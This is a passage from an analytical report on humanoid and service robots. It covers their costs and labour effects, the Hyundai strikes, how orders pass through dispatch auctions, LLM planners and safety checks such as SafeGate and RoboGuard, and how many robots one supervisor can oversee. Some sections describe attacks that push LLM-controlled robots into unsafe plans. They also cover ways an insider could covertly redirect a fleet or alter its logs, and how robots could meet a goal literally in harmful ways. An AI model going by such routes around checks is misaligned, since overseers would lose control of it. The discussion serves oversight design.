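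Other firms' totals differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one count of 19,100 worldwide for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). IDC's breakdown agrees with Counterpoint's, with 69 per cent going to research and education, performances and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two breakdowns may conflict less than they appear to, because a humanoid rented to dance at events is arguably in commercial use, even though it takes no work from cleaners.

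Shipment figures also overstate sales if they include robots that makers lend out for trials. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the Chinese market leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and machines that makers use themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Some other counts may include them.

Shipments are rising quickly whichever count is right. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Agibot alone expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. It may get closer to that number with small consumer models than with factory robots, since a firm it owns built 10,000 consumer robots in under two months, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026). Zhan Kun, Agibot's head of supply chain, told the Shanghai government's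 reporters that the main bottleneck had shifted from manufacturing to finding profitable uses.

Agibot has since proposed a better measure than shipments. It combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and their output efficiency. If the company multiplies the three, 100 robots working 10 hours each at half a person's pace produce 500 effective hours a day, or about 62 eight-hour human shifts. Gasgoo's report on the launch lists pilot sites, including hotels and a theme-park company, but gives no results from them.

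### What an hour of robot work costs

A simple estimate of the hourly cost is

$$c = \frac{P}{H} + m + e + \frac{w}{n}$$

where *P* is the purchase price, *H* the hours the robot works before it wears out, *m* maintenance per hour, *e* energy per hour, *w* the supervisor's hourly wage and *n* the number of robots that one supervisor looks after.

A robot that costs $30,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, or five years of ordinary day shifts, costs $3 an hour to buy. The price is realistic, since IDC valued the nearly 25,000 humanoids of early 2026 at a little over $740 million, or about $30,000 each. Maintenance at $1 an hour and energy at $0.10 bring the total to $4.10. With a $30-an-hour supervisor for every 11 robots, the full cost is about $6.80 per robot-hour. With one supervisor per robot, it is $34.10, and it would be cheaper for the supervisor to do the work.

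The other assumptions matter too. Each row below changes one of them and keeps 11 robots per supervisor.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | $6.83 an hour |
| The robot wears out after 3,000 hours | $13.83 an hour |
| The robot costs $99,000 | $13.73 an hour |
| The robot works at half a person's pace | $13.65 per human hour of work |

The 10,000 hours are a guess. Even the first robot that Agibot mass-produced, in August 2024, would have worked fewer than 5,000 hours by now on one shift a day. The price may also be too low for a capable worker, because IDC's average includes many small models for schools and shows. Chan reports that the Matrix-3, a full-sized humanoid with dexterous hands, costs about $99,000.

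General Robots, a robotics newsletter, estimates that a robot costs $26,000 per year, including only $2,000 for supervision. It assumes that managing 20 robots takes a tenth of one employee's time, or one full-time manager for 200 robots. It estimates that a human warehouse worker costs about $30 an hour, including taxes and overheads, or $60,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The robot is therefore much cheaper if it works as fast as the person and needs as little supervision as the newsletter assumes. The Nanchang trial did not report how fast its robots worked compared with people or how much supervision they needed.

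Forecasts put future costs much lower. William Blair, an investment firm, thinks operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) started from humanoids costing about $100,000 and assumed that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles. Todd concluded that the price could eventually drop below $10,000 and the operating cost below $1 an hour.

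At that rate, a tenfold price cut takes just over ten doublings, so production would have to grow about 1,300 times, from Todd's starting figure of roughly 10,000 robots a year to around 13 million. Reducing supervision would be harder. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour, each one must oversee more than 30 robots to bring the hourly cost per robot below $1, even if the robots are free. Todd's estimate is explicitly about a future in which robots can do many human jobs, and it holds only if they need almost no supervision.

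### Turning cleaners into guards

Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can be copied in seconds, but robots have to be built. Reassigning existing robots avoids that delay, because the owner only has to change their task.

Robot makers already sell similar machines for labour and security. Agibot's seven ready-made packages include commercial cleaning and security patrols, though the two may use different robot models. EngineAI, a Shenzhen company, told Chan that its full-sized humanoids could work as security guards or museum guides.

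Suppose the example town has a robot that mops the corridors of a public library at night. It has a map of the building, cameras, and a connection through which the town sends it updates, and it must detect people to avoid them. The robot therefore needs very little new software for the simplest guard duty, which is to send an alert when anyone is in the building after closing time, much as Salem's garage robots did.

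Getting permission to reassign a cleaning robot to security may take longer than changing its software. Someone needs an account that can assign the new task, and a town may need legal authority to record people, or the manufacturer's consent if the contract limits the robot to cleaning. Physical access is less of an obstacle, because the robot may already enter every office in a building, including some that a guard at the front desk never enters.

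Harder duties need training data, because a robot that has learned to recognise spilled coffee can't necessarily recognise a fight. Agibot's factory work gives a rough idea of the delay. Its first workstation took about four months to go live, and later ones took one to two weeks each. Patrol work is different but would probably follow a similar pattern, because robots of the same model can run the same software. Most of the wait would be for the first robot, and the other 149 could follow quickly.

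The town might also have to add equipment such as loudspeakers, sirens or thermal cameras. If it then moved all 150 labour robots to patrol, it would have 200 patrol robots instead of 50. With half of them charging at any time, about 100 would be out at once, up from 25. The people who judge the robots' alerts would have far more to review, and that workload limits how many robots they can usefully oversee.

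These robots would be weak guards. Neo's soft body and slow movement suit a kitchen but would be of little use against a burglar. Sacks described humanoids in general as fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings. A library robot might watch a corridor competently but fail on a wet, crowded street, where anyone could push it over or put a coat over its cameras.

Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. Somebody with enough access may be able to change the software settings that keep a robot slow and gentle near people, but no update can enlarge motors that are too small to hurt anyone. A town that wants its cleaning robots used only for cleaning should therefore prefer robots with weak motors to strong ones limited by software. Weight is a separate problem, because a row of heavy delivery robots could block a street just by parking in it.

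Full reassignment would be hard to hide, because bins would overflow and deliveries would stop. Residents might accept this for a few days after a flood, while the robots searched for stranded people. But a robot can also keep cleaning and report what it sees, and then nobody has an obvious reason to ask what has changed. This partial reassignment seems the most likely kind, since the owner loses almost nothing by it.

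### The strikes at Hyundai

Workers have begun to bargain over humanoid robots before most of them arrive. Hyundai Motor Group plans to use the Atlas humanoid, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then at other factories, including some in South Korea. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that the Korean union responded by demanding "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" in its 2026 wage talks, along with a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, describes the union's demand as a veto over the robots.

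In June, more than 86 per cent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to Lee. Stan gives 92 per cent, which may be the share of those who voted. The union then held 15 strikes totalling 60 hours between 13 July and 21 August, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). The last was its first full-day strike in ten years.

The dispute was probably still largely about money, although humanoid robots were a new and serious demand. Hyundai said in July that the dispute concerned pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go only to the American plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but 최 also lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main points of conflict, without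 mentioning robots.

The settlement fits that reading. Workers got a monthly rise of 100,000 won (about $72) and large bonuses, and Hyundai agreed to hire 500 technical staff by 2028. They got much less on robots. The company and the union agreed to share information about new projects and respond jointly to changes in the industry, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) adds that they will discuss employment when new businesses start. The reported terms don't give the union a veto or guarantee that robots won't replace anyone. Of the members who voted, 61.55 per cent accepted the deal.

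### What happens to the power to strike

The Hyundai workers had leverage because their strikes stopped production. Industry sources told The Korea Times that the strikes reduced output by about 55,200 vehicles and sales by 2.3 trillion won. The plants run two shifts, so 60 hours of strikes stopped production for about 120 hours. Each lost hour meant roughly 460 fewer cars and 19 billion won (nearly $14 million) in lost sales. Hyundai's estimate of lost sales was lower, at more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*).

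If robots could keep half of the output going during a strike, the union would have to stay out twice as long to do the same damage, and its members would lose twice as much pay. But on a real assembly line, one unstaffed station can stop everything after it, so workers might keep most of their leverage until robots could do nearly every job. They could then lose it quickly, once managers could fill the few remaining human posts for a week. A largely automated plant abroad would also help the company withstand a strike at home.

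In the example town, 150 labour robots with one supervisor for every 11 would need 14 supervisors on a shift. Those 14 could stop the town's cleaning and deliveries by walking out, so each would have more leverage than a street cleaner does today. But a council that wanted to break the strike would only need to replace 14 people or pay them enough to stay. It could also set some of the robots to guard the depot against pickets, whereas an employer today needs one group of people willing to take the strikers' jobs and another willing to guard the gates. Making strikes easier to break would affect more than wages, because refusing to work is also one way a population can resist an illegitimate government.

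The usual reply is that robots take jobs nobody wants. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at Agibot, told the Shanghai government's reporters that robots help factories that struggle to recruit or keep staff, and Chan notes that China has an ageing population and rising labour costs. This is a good reply where a post would otherwise stay empty, because a robot that scrubs floors there benefits the town without replacing a striker.

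The claim that robots fill jobs people don't want is weaker for the Hyundai plants, where the union was fighting to keep jobs its members plainly wanted. A shortage also depends on the wage. An employer who can't find cleaners at $15 an hour might find plenty at $22. Scarcity would normally push pay up, so robots can weaken workers' bargaining position even when they fill only vacancies. Yao also praised robots for having no "unscheduled absences", which from an employer's point of view would include strikes. Before buying robots, a town could test the claim by checking how long the jobs had been empty and whether anyone had offered higher pay.

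## How an order reaches a robot

A duty supervisor in the example town tells the patrol fleet to "check the school gate and report". Before any robot moves, the town's computers must confirm who is giving the order and whether that person is allowed to give it. They then convert the words into a task, choose a robot, plan what it will do and check the plan. Afterwards the robot sends a report and the system stores a record. People or software can alter or block the order at every step, often without the supervisor seeing it.

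### Identity, permission and the task

The supervisor proves their identity with a password, a card or both. Whoever administers the accounts can block the order by suspending the supervisor's account, or let somebody else give orders by creating a new one. The sender can also be a machine. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for the Australian military, defines an "authorised entity" as either a human operator or a machine with authority to direct a system. An alarm on the school gate could send the same order while everyone is asleep. The town would have to decide in advance what the alarm may order, because a faulty sensor could otherwise send robots to the gate all night.

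The system checks permissions separately. The supervisor's account might cover patrol robots but not cleaning robots, or public streets but not school grounds. Anyone who can edit these permissions can change who controls the fleet without sending it an order.

The software must then turn the sentence into a kind of task it can handle, and this step can lose much of the meaning. OSRF's *Tasks in RMF* lists three kinds of task that come with Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robots from different makers: cleaning, delivery and "loop", which means travelling back and forth between places. Loop is the closest to checking a gate, but a robot could complete it by driving there and back without looking at the gate. A developer could add a task that includes photographing the latch, but then the developer, rather than the supervisor, would have decided what "check" means.

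### An auction for the job

Several robots could go to the gate. In Open-RMF, a program called the dispatcher announces the task, and each fleet's software replies with a bid, its estimated cost of doing the job. The dispatcher picks the bid with the lowest cost or the earliest finish, depending on its settings.

A simplified auction between three robots shows how the arithmetic works. Let each robot's bid be

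$$b = t + w\,e$$

where *t* is the number of minutes it needs to reach the gate, *e* is the percentage of its battery the job would use, and *w* is how many minutes of delay the town would accept to save one per cent of battery. The town has set *w* to 0.5.

| Robot | Travel time | Battery used | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on wheels | 6 minutes | 8% | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| B, on four legs | 4 minutes | 16% | 4 + 8 = 12 |
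| C, on wheels with a large battery | 9 minutes | 4% | 9 + 2 = 11 |

Robot A wins, although B would arrive two minutes sooner. B would win if *w* were below 0.25, and C would win if it were above 0.75. A technician who changes *w* can therefore change which robot goes to incidents all over town, and the supervisor might never notice.

Real bids also have to account for jobs a robot has already accepted. Open-RMF's planner adds a charging stop when a robot's battery is too low for its list of tasks, so a nearby robot can lose a job to a distant one with a fuller battery.

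A fleet can also fail to bid at all. The forum thread *Idle robot doesn't submit bid* gives two possible causes: the destination is missing from the fleet's map, or the fleet's software takes longer to calculate a bid than the dispatcher allows. Deleting "school gate" from the map would therefore stop the fleet from accepting jobs there. The dispatcher cannot tell whether every fleet has replied because it doesn't know which fleets exist, according to a reply to dillonloh (2024) in *Why a strict bidding time window system vs a timeout system*.

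If the town paid robot makers by the job, a maker could also dishonestly win more work by having its software understate travel times in its bids. The town could check for this by comparing bids with actual journey times. It could also test a new value of *w* safely, because the auction message has a "dry run" setting under which fleets bid but nobody gets the task, according to ROS's *BidNotice*.

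### Language models as planners

Robot A now needs a plan, which a language model can write from the supervisor's own words. Gong and colleagues describe the steps after planning as

$$a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t), \qquad c_t = K(a_t, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$$

The robot combines its plan *p* with its observations *o* to choose an action *a*. It then turns the action into motor commands *c* that suit its current physical state *x*, and carrying out those commands changes its state. For the school gate, the plan might be to drive there, photograph the latch and send the picture. One action would be turning the camera towards the latch, and the motor commands would set how fast the camera turns.

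A large language model, or a similar model that also takes in images, usually does the planning. A vision-language-action model both plans and chooses actions, so it can turn an instruction and a camera image into a movement. People and programs can check a written plan before the robot moves, but a vision-language-action model may not produce one.

Planners can fail even when they interpret an instruction correctly. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which robots run by language models routinely failed to reject dangerous or unlawful instructions. It also cites another study in which manipulated instructions or images reduced robots' performance by 19 to 30 per cent.

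Models can also misstate the rules that a plan has to follow. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true always or eventually. Take a rule that the robot must stay off the playground (*p*) whenever children are there (*c*). The correct version is

$$\Box\,(c \rightarrow \neg p)$$

which means that at all times, if children are there, the robot is not on the playground. A model might instead write

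$$\Box\,(c \rightarrow \Diamond \neg p)$$

where the diamond means "now or at some later time". This formula is just as grammatical, but it lets the robot stay among the children as long as it leaves eventually. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote such formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether they had the right meaning. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a syntax check would still miss them.

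### Checks that can reject a plan

A separate safety check can catch some of these errors. SafeGate, a system built by Obi and colleagues, examines an order before planning starts. A language model lists hazards that could come from the task, the place and the person the robot is serving, including physical injury, intimidation and invasion of privacy. A program with fixed rules then authorises the order, rejects it or asks for more information. It would reject an order to throw a knife at someone, because nothing could make that safe. For the school gate, it might ask whether children are still in the playground.

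If SafeGate authorises an order, it also sets conditions for carrying it out. Some must hold throughout, some before a particular action, and others make the robot stop at once. In tests on 230 commands, 30 simulated scenes and a real robot, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands than the systems it was compared with, but still accepted most harmless ones.

The fixed rules can only act on the language model's output. If the model misses a hazard and doesn't flag any missing information, SafeGate authorises the order by default. SafeGate also doesn't check whether the person giving the order has the authority to give it. An order to photograph everyone at the gate might raise a privacy hazard, but SafeGate would treat it the same way whether it came from the head teacher or a supervisor dismissed last week.

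Another system, RoboGuard, checks the plan itself. It uses a protected language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic that fits the robot's surroundings, then changes the plan where it conflicts with those rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that under the worst attacks tested, RoboGuard reduced the rate at which robots carried out unsafe plans from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. If an attacker had a 3 per cent chance each time and could keep trying, they would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. The town would therefore want an alert after a few rejected orders as well as the check.

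A more restrictive approach is to let the language model choose only from preset skills, while separate software works out and verifies the motion, as Hong et al. (2026) do in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*. Their work concerns robots that handle objects, but the same idea could apply to patrols. If a patrol robot's only skills were driving to a mapped place, taking a picture and sending it, a misread order could send it to the wrong school but couldn't make it grab anyone.

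Sometimes only part of an order is harmful, as in "check the school gate and frighten off the teenagers". *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a planner that splits an order into smaller tasks, drops the illegitimate ones and plans the rest. The robot would check the gate and leave the teenagers alone. It would also need to tell the supervisor what it left out, since the supervisor might otherwise assume the teenagers had gone.

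Checks can also be too strict. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that in one study of software agents, blocking unsafe actions also kept the agents from completing some tasks. If a check blocked many ordinary orders, supervisors would probably look for a way to switch it off.

### Movement, report and record

A control system can then send the order to the robot using VDA 5050, a set of message formats that lets one system direct robots from several makers. The German car industry's association, VDA, developed it with the machinery industry's association, VDMA. The current version, 3.0.0, appears in VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

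In VDA 5050, an order contains a chain of points and the stretches between them. The control system releases part of the chain, and the robot must stop at the last released point unless the system releases more. If the robot loses its connection, it carries on to that point, and a cancellation sent over the same network may not reach it. At the K5's top speed of 3 miles an hour, a released route of 400 metres would mean up to five minutes of driving without contact. Releasing less of the route at a time gives closer control, but the robot would keep halting in places with a poor signal.

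The robot can reject an order that is garbled, asks for something it can't do, starts too far away or arrives while it is busy with another. None of VDA's checks for accepting an order covers who sent it. VDA leaves security to whoever sets up the server that relays the messages, so anyone able to send messages straight to that server could bypass the earlier checks on identity and permission. The control system also keeps the rules about which robots may use which routes. It doesn't send these rules to the robots, so they would have nothing to check against if someone changed the rules.

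A person standing next to the robot can also block the order by switching the robot to manual mode. This clears its current order, and the control system may not send another until the mode changes back.

On the way, the robot reports its status after every important event and at least every 30 seconds. The answer about the gate may pass through more software before it reaches the supervisor. If a language model reduces the photograph to "gate closed", a supervisor who never opens the picture has to trust that summary.

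The last step is logging. Pilling recommended "black box" recording of machines' decisions and what led to them, with a common clock so that investigators can trace causes. For the school gate, the log should contain the supervisor's exact words, the resulting task, the bids, the plan, the result of each check and any changes to the settings. If the log held only the final order, investigators could tell that robot A went to the school, but not whether it went because of the supervisor's instruction, a misreading of that instruction or an altered setting. An administrator who can edit the log can hide changes to the settings, so a second copy should go to someone outside the chain of command, such as the town's auditor.

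### One system for several makers' robots

Shared interfaces make it easier for a town to buy robots from different companies and to replace a supplier, but the town still depends partly on the makers. VDA 5050 defines mobile robots as machines that transport materials, so patrol robots fall outside its definition, even if they could use the same messages. It also lets makers keep their own special functions, according to IFL's *VDA 5050 in Logistics Operations*. A siren or a door-opening arm might still need the maker's software.

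Open-RMF covers more of the building around the robots. It began in 2018 with money from Singapore's health ministry, which wanted robots from different companies to share hospital corridors, doors and lifts. According to Open-RMF's roadmap, airports, shopping centres, hotels and libraries have since tried or adopted it. Slides from ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* show that when two robots need the same spot, one gets a reservation and the other waits at a parking place.

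The auction is part of the existing version of Open-RMF. Its developers are building a replacement with separate modules for traffic, tasks, carrying out plans and monitoring. The first stage is meant to include a connection to VDA 5050. The work was still under way in August 2026, when Interop SIG (2026), a group that works to make robot systems compatible, scheduled a session on two contributors' progress.

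Fleet management software sits between each robot's own software and Open-RMF. It keeps the robots connected and tracks their condition. In its April meeting notice, the group complains that robot developers keep building private versions of this software with essentially the same functions, and introduces a planned open-source alternative, OpenRobOps. A private version could prevent the town from inspecting part of the path its orders take.

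Connecting every robot to one system also creates a risk. An administrator who previously had access only to the patrol robots might gain access to the cleaning and delivery robots, which would make it much easier to reassign them to security.

### Who decides when the network fails

The town could let a central server make most decisions. The server can see every robot and every task, so it can look for the best overall assignment. But as Lott and Honary (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, this puts communication, computing and decision-making authority in one place. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its signal finishes its released route and waits. If the server fails, the whole fleet does the same, probably within minutes. Whoever administers the server has power over the fleet, and that could be a supplier's employee rather than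 the police chief.

Robots can instead divide the work by exchanging messages. Lott and Honary tested six methods of coordination in simulations of four robots that had to visit ten places. They ran 500 different layouts under each of 25 communication conditions, from perfect to very poor. A robot that missed the message about a completed visit could go to the same place again. When the robots had to agree on a division of work before setting off, two of the methods stayed reliable in every condition, while three others became unstable or failed as communication got worse.

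A network failure in this arrangement is therefore more likely to cause duplicated or missed jobs than a complete halt. Real streets could be harder than the simulation, where warnings about possible collisions always got through.

Control is more concentrated than it appears, because every robot follows rules that somebody wrote. In Lott and Honary's tests, one method gave the least total travel, but a different one kept the longest single route shortest. A person therefore has to choose between saving battery and finishing early, and whoever can update the robots' software can change that choice. The robots may also have temporary leaders. In *Multi-Robot Coordination in V2X Environments* (2026), a robot that needs help becomes the leader, and nearby robots that can help join as followers. A police chief might then struggle to tell which robot was directing the others.

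With central goals and local decisions, the town sets destinations and rules, and each robot works out how to follow them. VDA (2026) added this option in version 3.0 of its interface, which lets robots plan their own routes between set points while obeying rules for different zones. The town could make the school grounds a zone that robots need explicit permission to enter, even if their orders include a point inside. A robot would request access and stay out if no answer came in time. During a network failure, it could still finish its released route through ordinary streets, but it could enter the school grounds only if it already had permission.

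The town would probably do best if the control system set the goals and each robot made local decisions. A server can't plan around every pram and parked van, but residents need to know who decided that robots may enter a school. The control system still has most of the power, since only it may change the zones. Open-RMF's auction is similar, because each fleet calculates its own bids but the dispatcher awards the job.

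### Orders that state an intention

The supervisor could have said "make sure nobody gets into the school tonight" and left the method to the robots. Armies call this mission command. A commander states the purpose of an order, and subordinates decide how to achieve it, so they can adapt if the plan fails or they lose contact. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) argues that mission command is meant only for people commanding other people, because machines lack the emotional and moral side of human judgement.

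Bunker was writing about armed robots, and honour or self-sacrifice matters less when the job is checking a gate. But a robot can follow even a simple order without doing what the user intended. Open-RMF plans to let users define a task by the conditions that must be true at the end, with software choosing the actions. If the condition is "the gate is closed", a robot with an arm could find the gate open, push it shut and report success. A human guard would probably wonder why it was open and look for a burglar, or for a caretaker who was still inside. If the condition is "nobody enters before 7 a.m.", a heavy robot could park across the gateway and block a fire engine too.

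People usually fill such gaps with knowledge that nobody thought to put into the order. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, give the example of a soldier who tells a robot squad to watch "a shed in the back", when the robots may not have mapped the area yet. Today's models are much better at recognising a shed in a picture, but recognising it doesn't reveal why the soldier is worried about it.

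Ten robots with the same model and settings are more likely than ten human guards to misinterpret a vague order in the same way at once, which is a common-mode failure. The guards will probably interpret the order in different ways, and one of them might ask what it means. The robots are also easier to correct, because one software update can reach all ten.

Supervisors can make robots more predictable by using what Young and Kott call a playbook. The supervisor picks a prepared plan, such as a night check of the school, adjusts the details and takes over individual tasks if necessary. This works well for events that somebody foresaw. For anything else, the robot could send its plan to the supervisor before moving, and the supervisor could reject it if, for example, the robot planned to park across the gateway until morning. Checking each plan might take a minute, and a supervisor with many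 robots may not have that time.

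## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting too long. It depends mainly on neglect time, which is how long a robot works well without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to deal with a robot that needs attention.

### The basic formula

Suppose each patrol robot in the example town works for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes the supervisor 2 minutes. While the first robot works through its next 20 minutes, the supervisor has time to help ten others. That makes 11 robots in all, or in general

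$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where *NT* is neglect time and *IT* is interaction time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the idea of fan-out to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003, and cites a 2005 paper by Crandall, Goodrich, Olsen and Nielsen for the definition. It also cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots.

Harder tasks give much lower numbers. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, so the robot that could plan took up 43 per cent of that time and the other took up 60 per cent. Olsen and Wood tested simulated robots in a search task and found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about 8, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).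 They suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task.

Recent timings vary even more. The drones in *FleetScape* (2026) each needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds. This implies a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practising with a test tube needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, and one practising with a disk needed 21 seconds in 2,472 seconds. One person could in theory keep up with 32 robots on the first task and 117 on the second, though both figures extrapolate from a single robot. A supplier's claim that "one person can run 30 robots" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the place.

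A supplier's figure for neglect time also depends on how the supplier defines the term. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) found several definitions in use, including the time until performance drops below expectations and the time a robot runs without anyone intervening. A patrol robot with mud on its camera may drive around all night without anyone intervening, so its neglect time would be long under the second definition but very short under the first.

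This problem came up in an underground robot contest that allowed each team one human supervisor. One team designed its robots to need very little human interaction. At the first event, its supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). The team later gave the supervisor more control, including a joystick.

### Waiting for the supervisor

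The basic formula works only if the robots take turns. Eleven robots that each need 2 minutes of help every 22 minutes fill the supervisor's whole shift, so a robot that calls at a bad moment has to wait. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell corrected for this by adding waiting time, *WT*, to interaction time:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

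Waiting time includes the queue and any delay before the supervisor notices that something is wrong. If the town's robots wait 3 minutes on average, fan-out drops from 11 to 20/(2 + 3) + 1 = 5. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, the predicted fan-out fell by up to 67 per cent when waiting time was included, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening.

The correction is rough, because a waiting robot doesn't always take up the supervisor's time, and the wait depends on how many robots there are. A standard queueing model accounts for both. The assumptions here are that robots call at random, after an average of 20 minutes, and that calls vary in length, averaging 2 minutes.

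| Robots per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 robots, the average wait for help is twice as long as the time the help takes. That may be fine for a cleaning robot stuck in a corridor, but it is a long time for a patrol robot that has found someone injured.

To supervise all 200 of its robots, the town would need 19 supervisors per shift at a fan-out of 11 and 40 at a fan-out of 5. Staffing one post around the clock takes just over four employees, so the town would have to employ about 80 people in the first case and 168 in the second. At $30 an hour per supervisor, the lower fan-out would raise the cost of supervision from $2.73 to $6 per robot-hour.

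Even 40 supervisors could struggle if all the robots needed help at once. Suppose a power cut stops the lifts and automatic doors, and all 11 of a supervisor's robots request help. If each problem takes 2 minutes to solve, the last robot waits 20 minutes while the supervisor helps the other ten. With five robots, the last one waits 8 minutes. Both figures are optimistic, since problems during a power cut may well take longer to solve.

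A hailstorm in Beijing similarly stopped many of Pony.ai's driverless taxis in September 2025. *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* (Wong) describes a remote worker who spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. The cars had already pulled over by themselves, which made the wait much less dangerous. Fleets can also stall because of their own faults. *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that this happened to nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026.

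A town could reduce waits at ordinary times by letting any free supervisor take the next call, so that nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue. But the supervisor who answers may know nothing about the robot, the street or what happened there ten minutes earlier. A shared queue also helps very little in a power cut, when every supervisor is busy.

### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

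The best evidence for a much higher fan-out comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where one person, the swarm commander, ran their team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset. They conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

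Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the CCAST team had 183 vehicles, including 139 drones. Adams says in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that more than 100 were deployed at the same time.

To find out whether this was too much for one person, the researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from wearable sensors. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams says the overload typically lasted three to five minutes at a time, for example on a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour.

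The commander could manage so many vehicles because most orders went to groups. If one 2-minute order sets ten robots to work, the interaction time is 12 seconds per robot. With a neglect time of 20 minutes, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 101. The commander mostly launched a prepared plan or picked from a set of plays, much like the playbook Young and Kott describe. The vehicles found their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could call its own replacement.

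The job was easier than guarding a town. The exercise had only two commanders, who worked different shifts, and both had helped develop the system and used it for 3 to 8 hours a week. Other staff changed the drones' batteries by hand. The "hostiles" and bombs were printed tags that the vehicles identified using their cameras and a lookup table, so nobody had to judge whether a stranger was dangerous. The study also measured the commanders' workload rather than how many mistakes they made, and it estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it with a sensor.

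In the example town, one person could therefore plausibly send 50 patrol robots to search a park for a missing child, but couldn't deal with 50 alarms in different streets, because each alarm would need its own decision.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

Robotaxi companies provide better evidence about daily service. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). With the same number of agents, that would be about 50 vehicles per agent.

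Other ratios are much lower. Wong reports that Goldman Sachs estimates 6 vehicles per remote worker now and expects 26 by 2035. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Part of the difference may come from whether the figures count only people on shift or everyone employed. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 290 full-time employees, so Waymo would have only about 10 vehicles per employee in the role. The jobs also differ. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, notes that Baidu's remote staff can steer, brake and accelerate a car, while Waymo's only give advice. Baidu's staff can't help another car while they are driving one.

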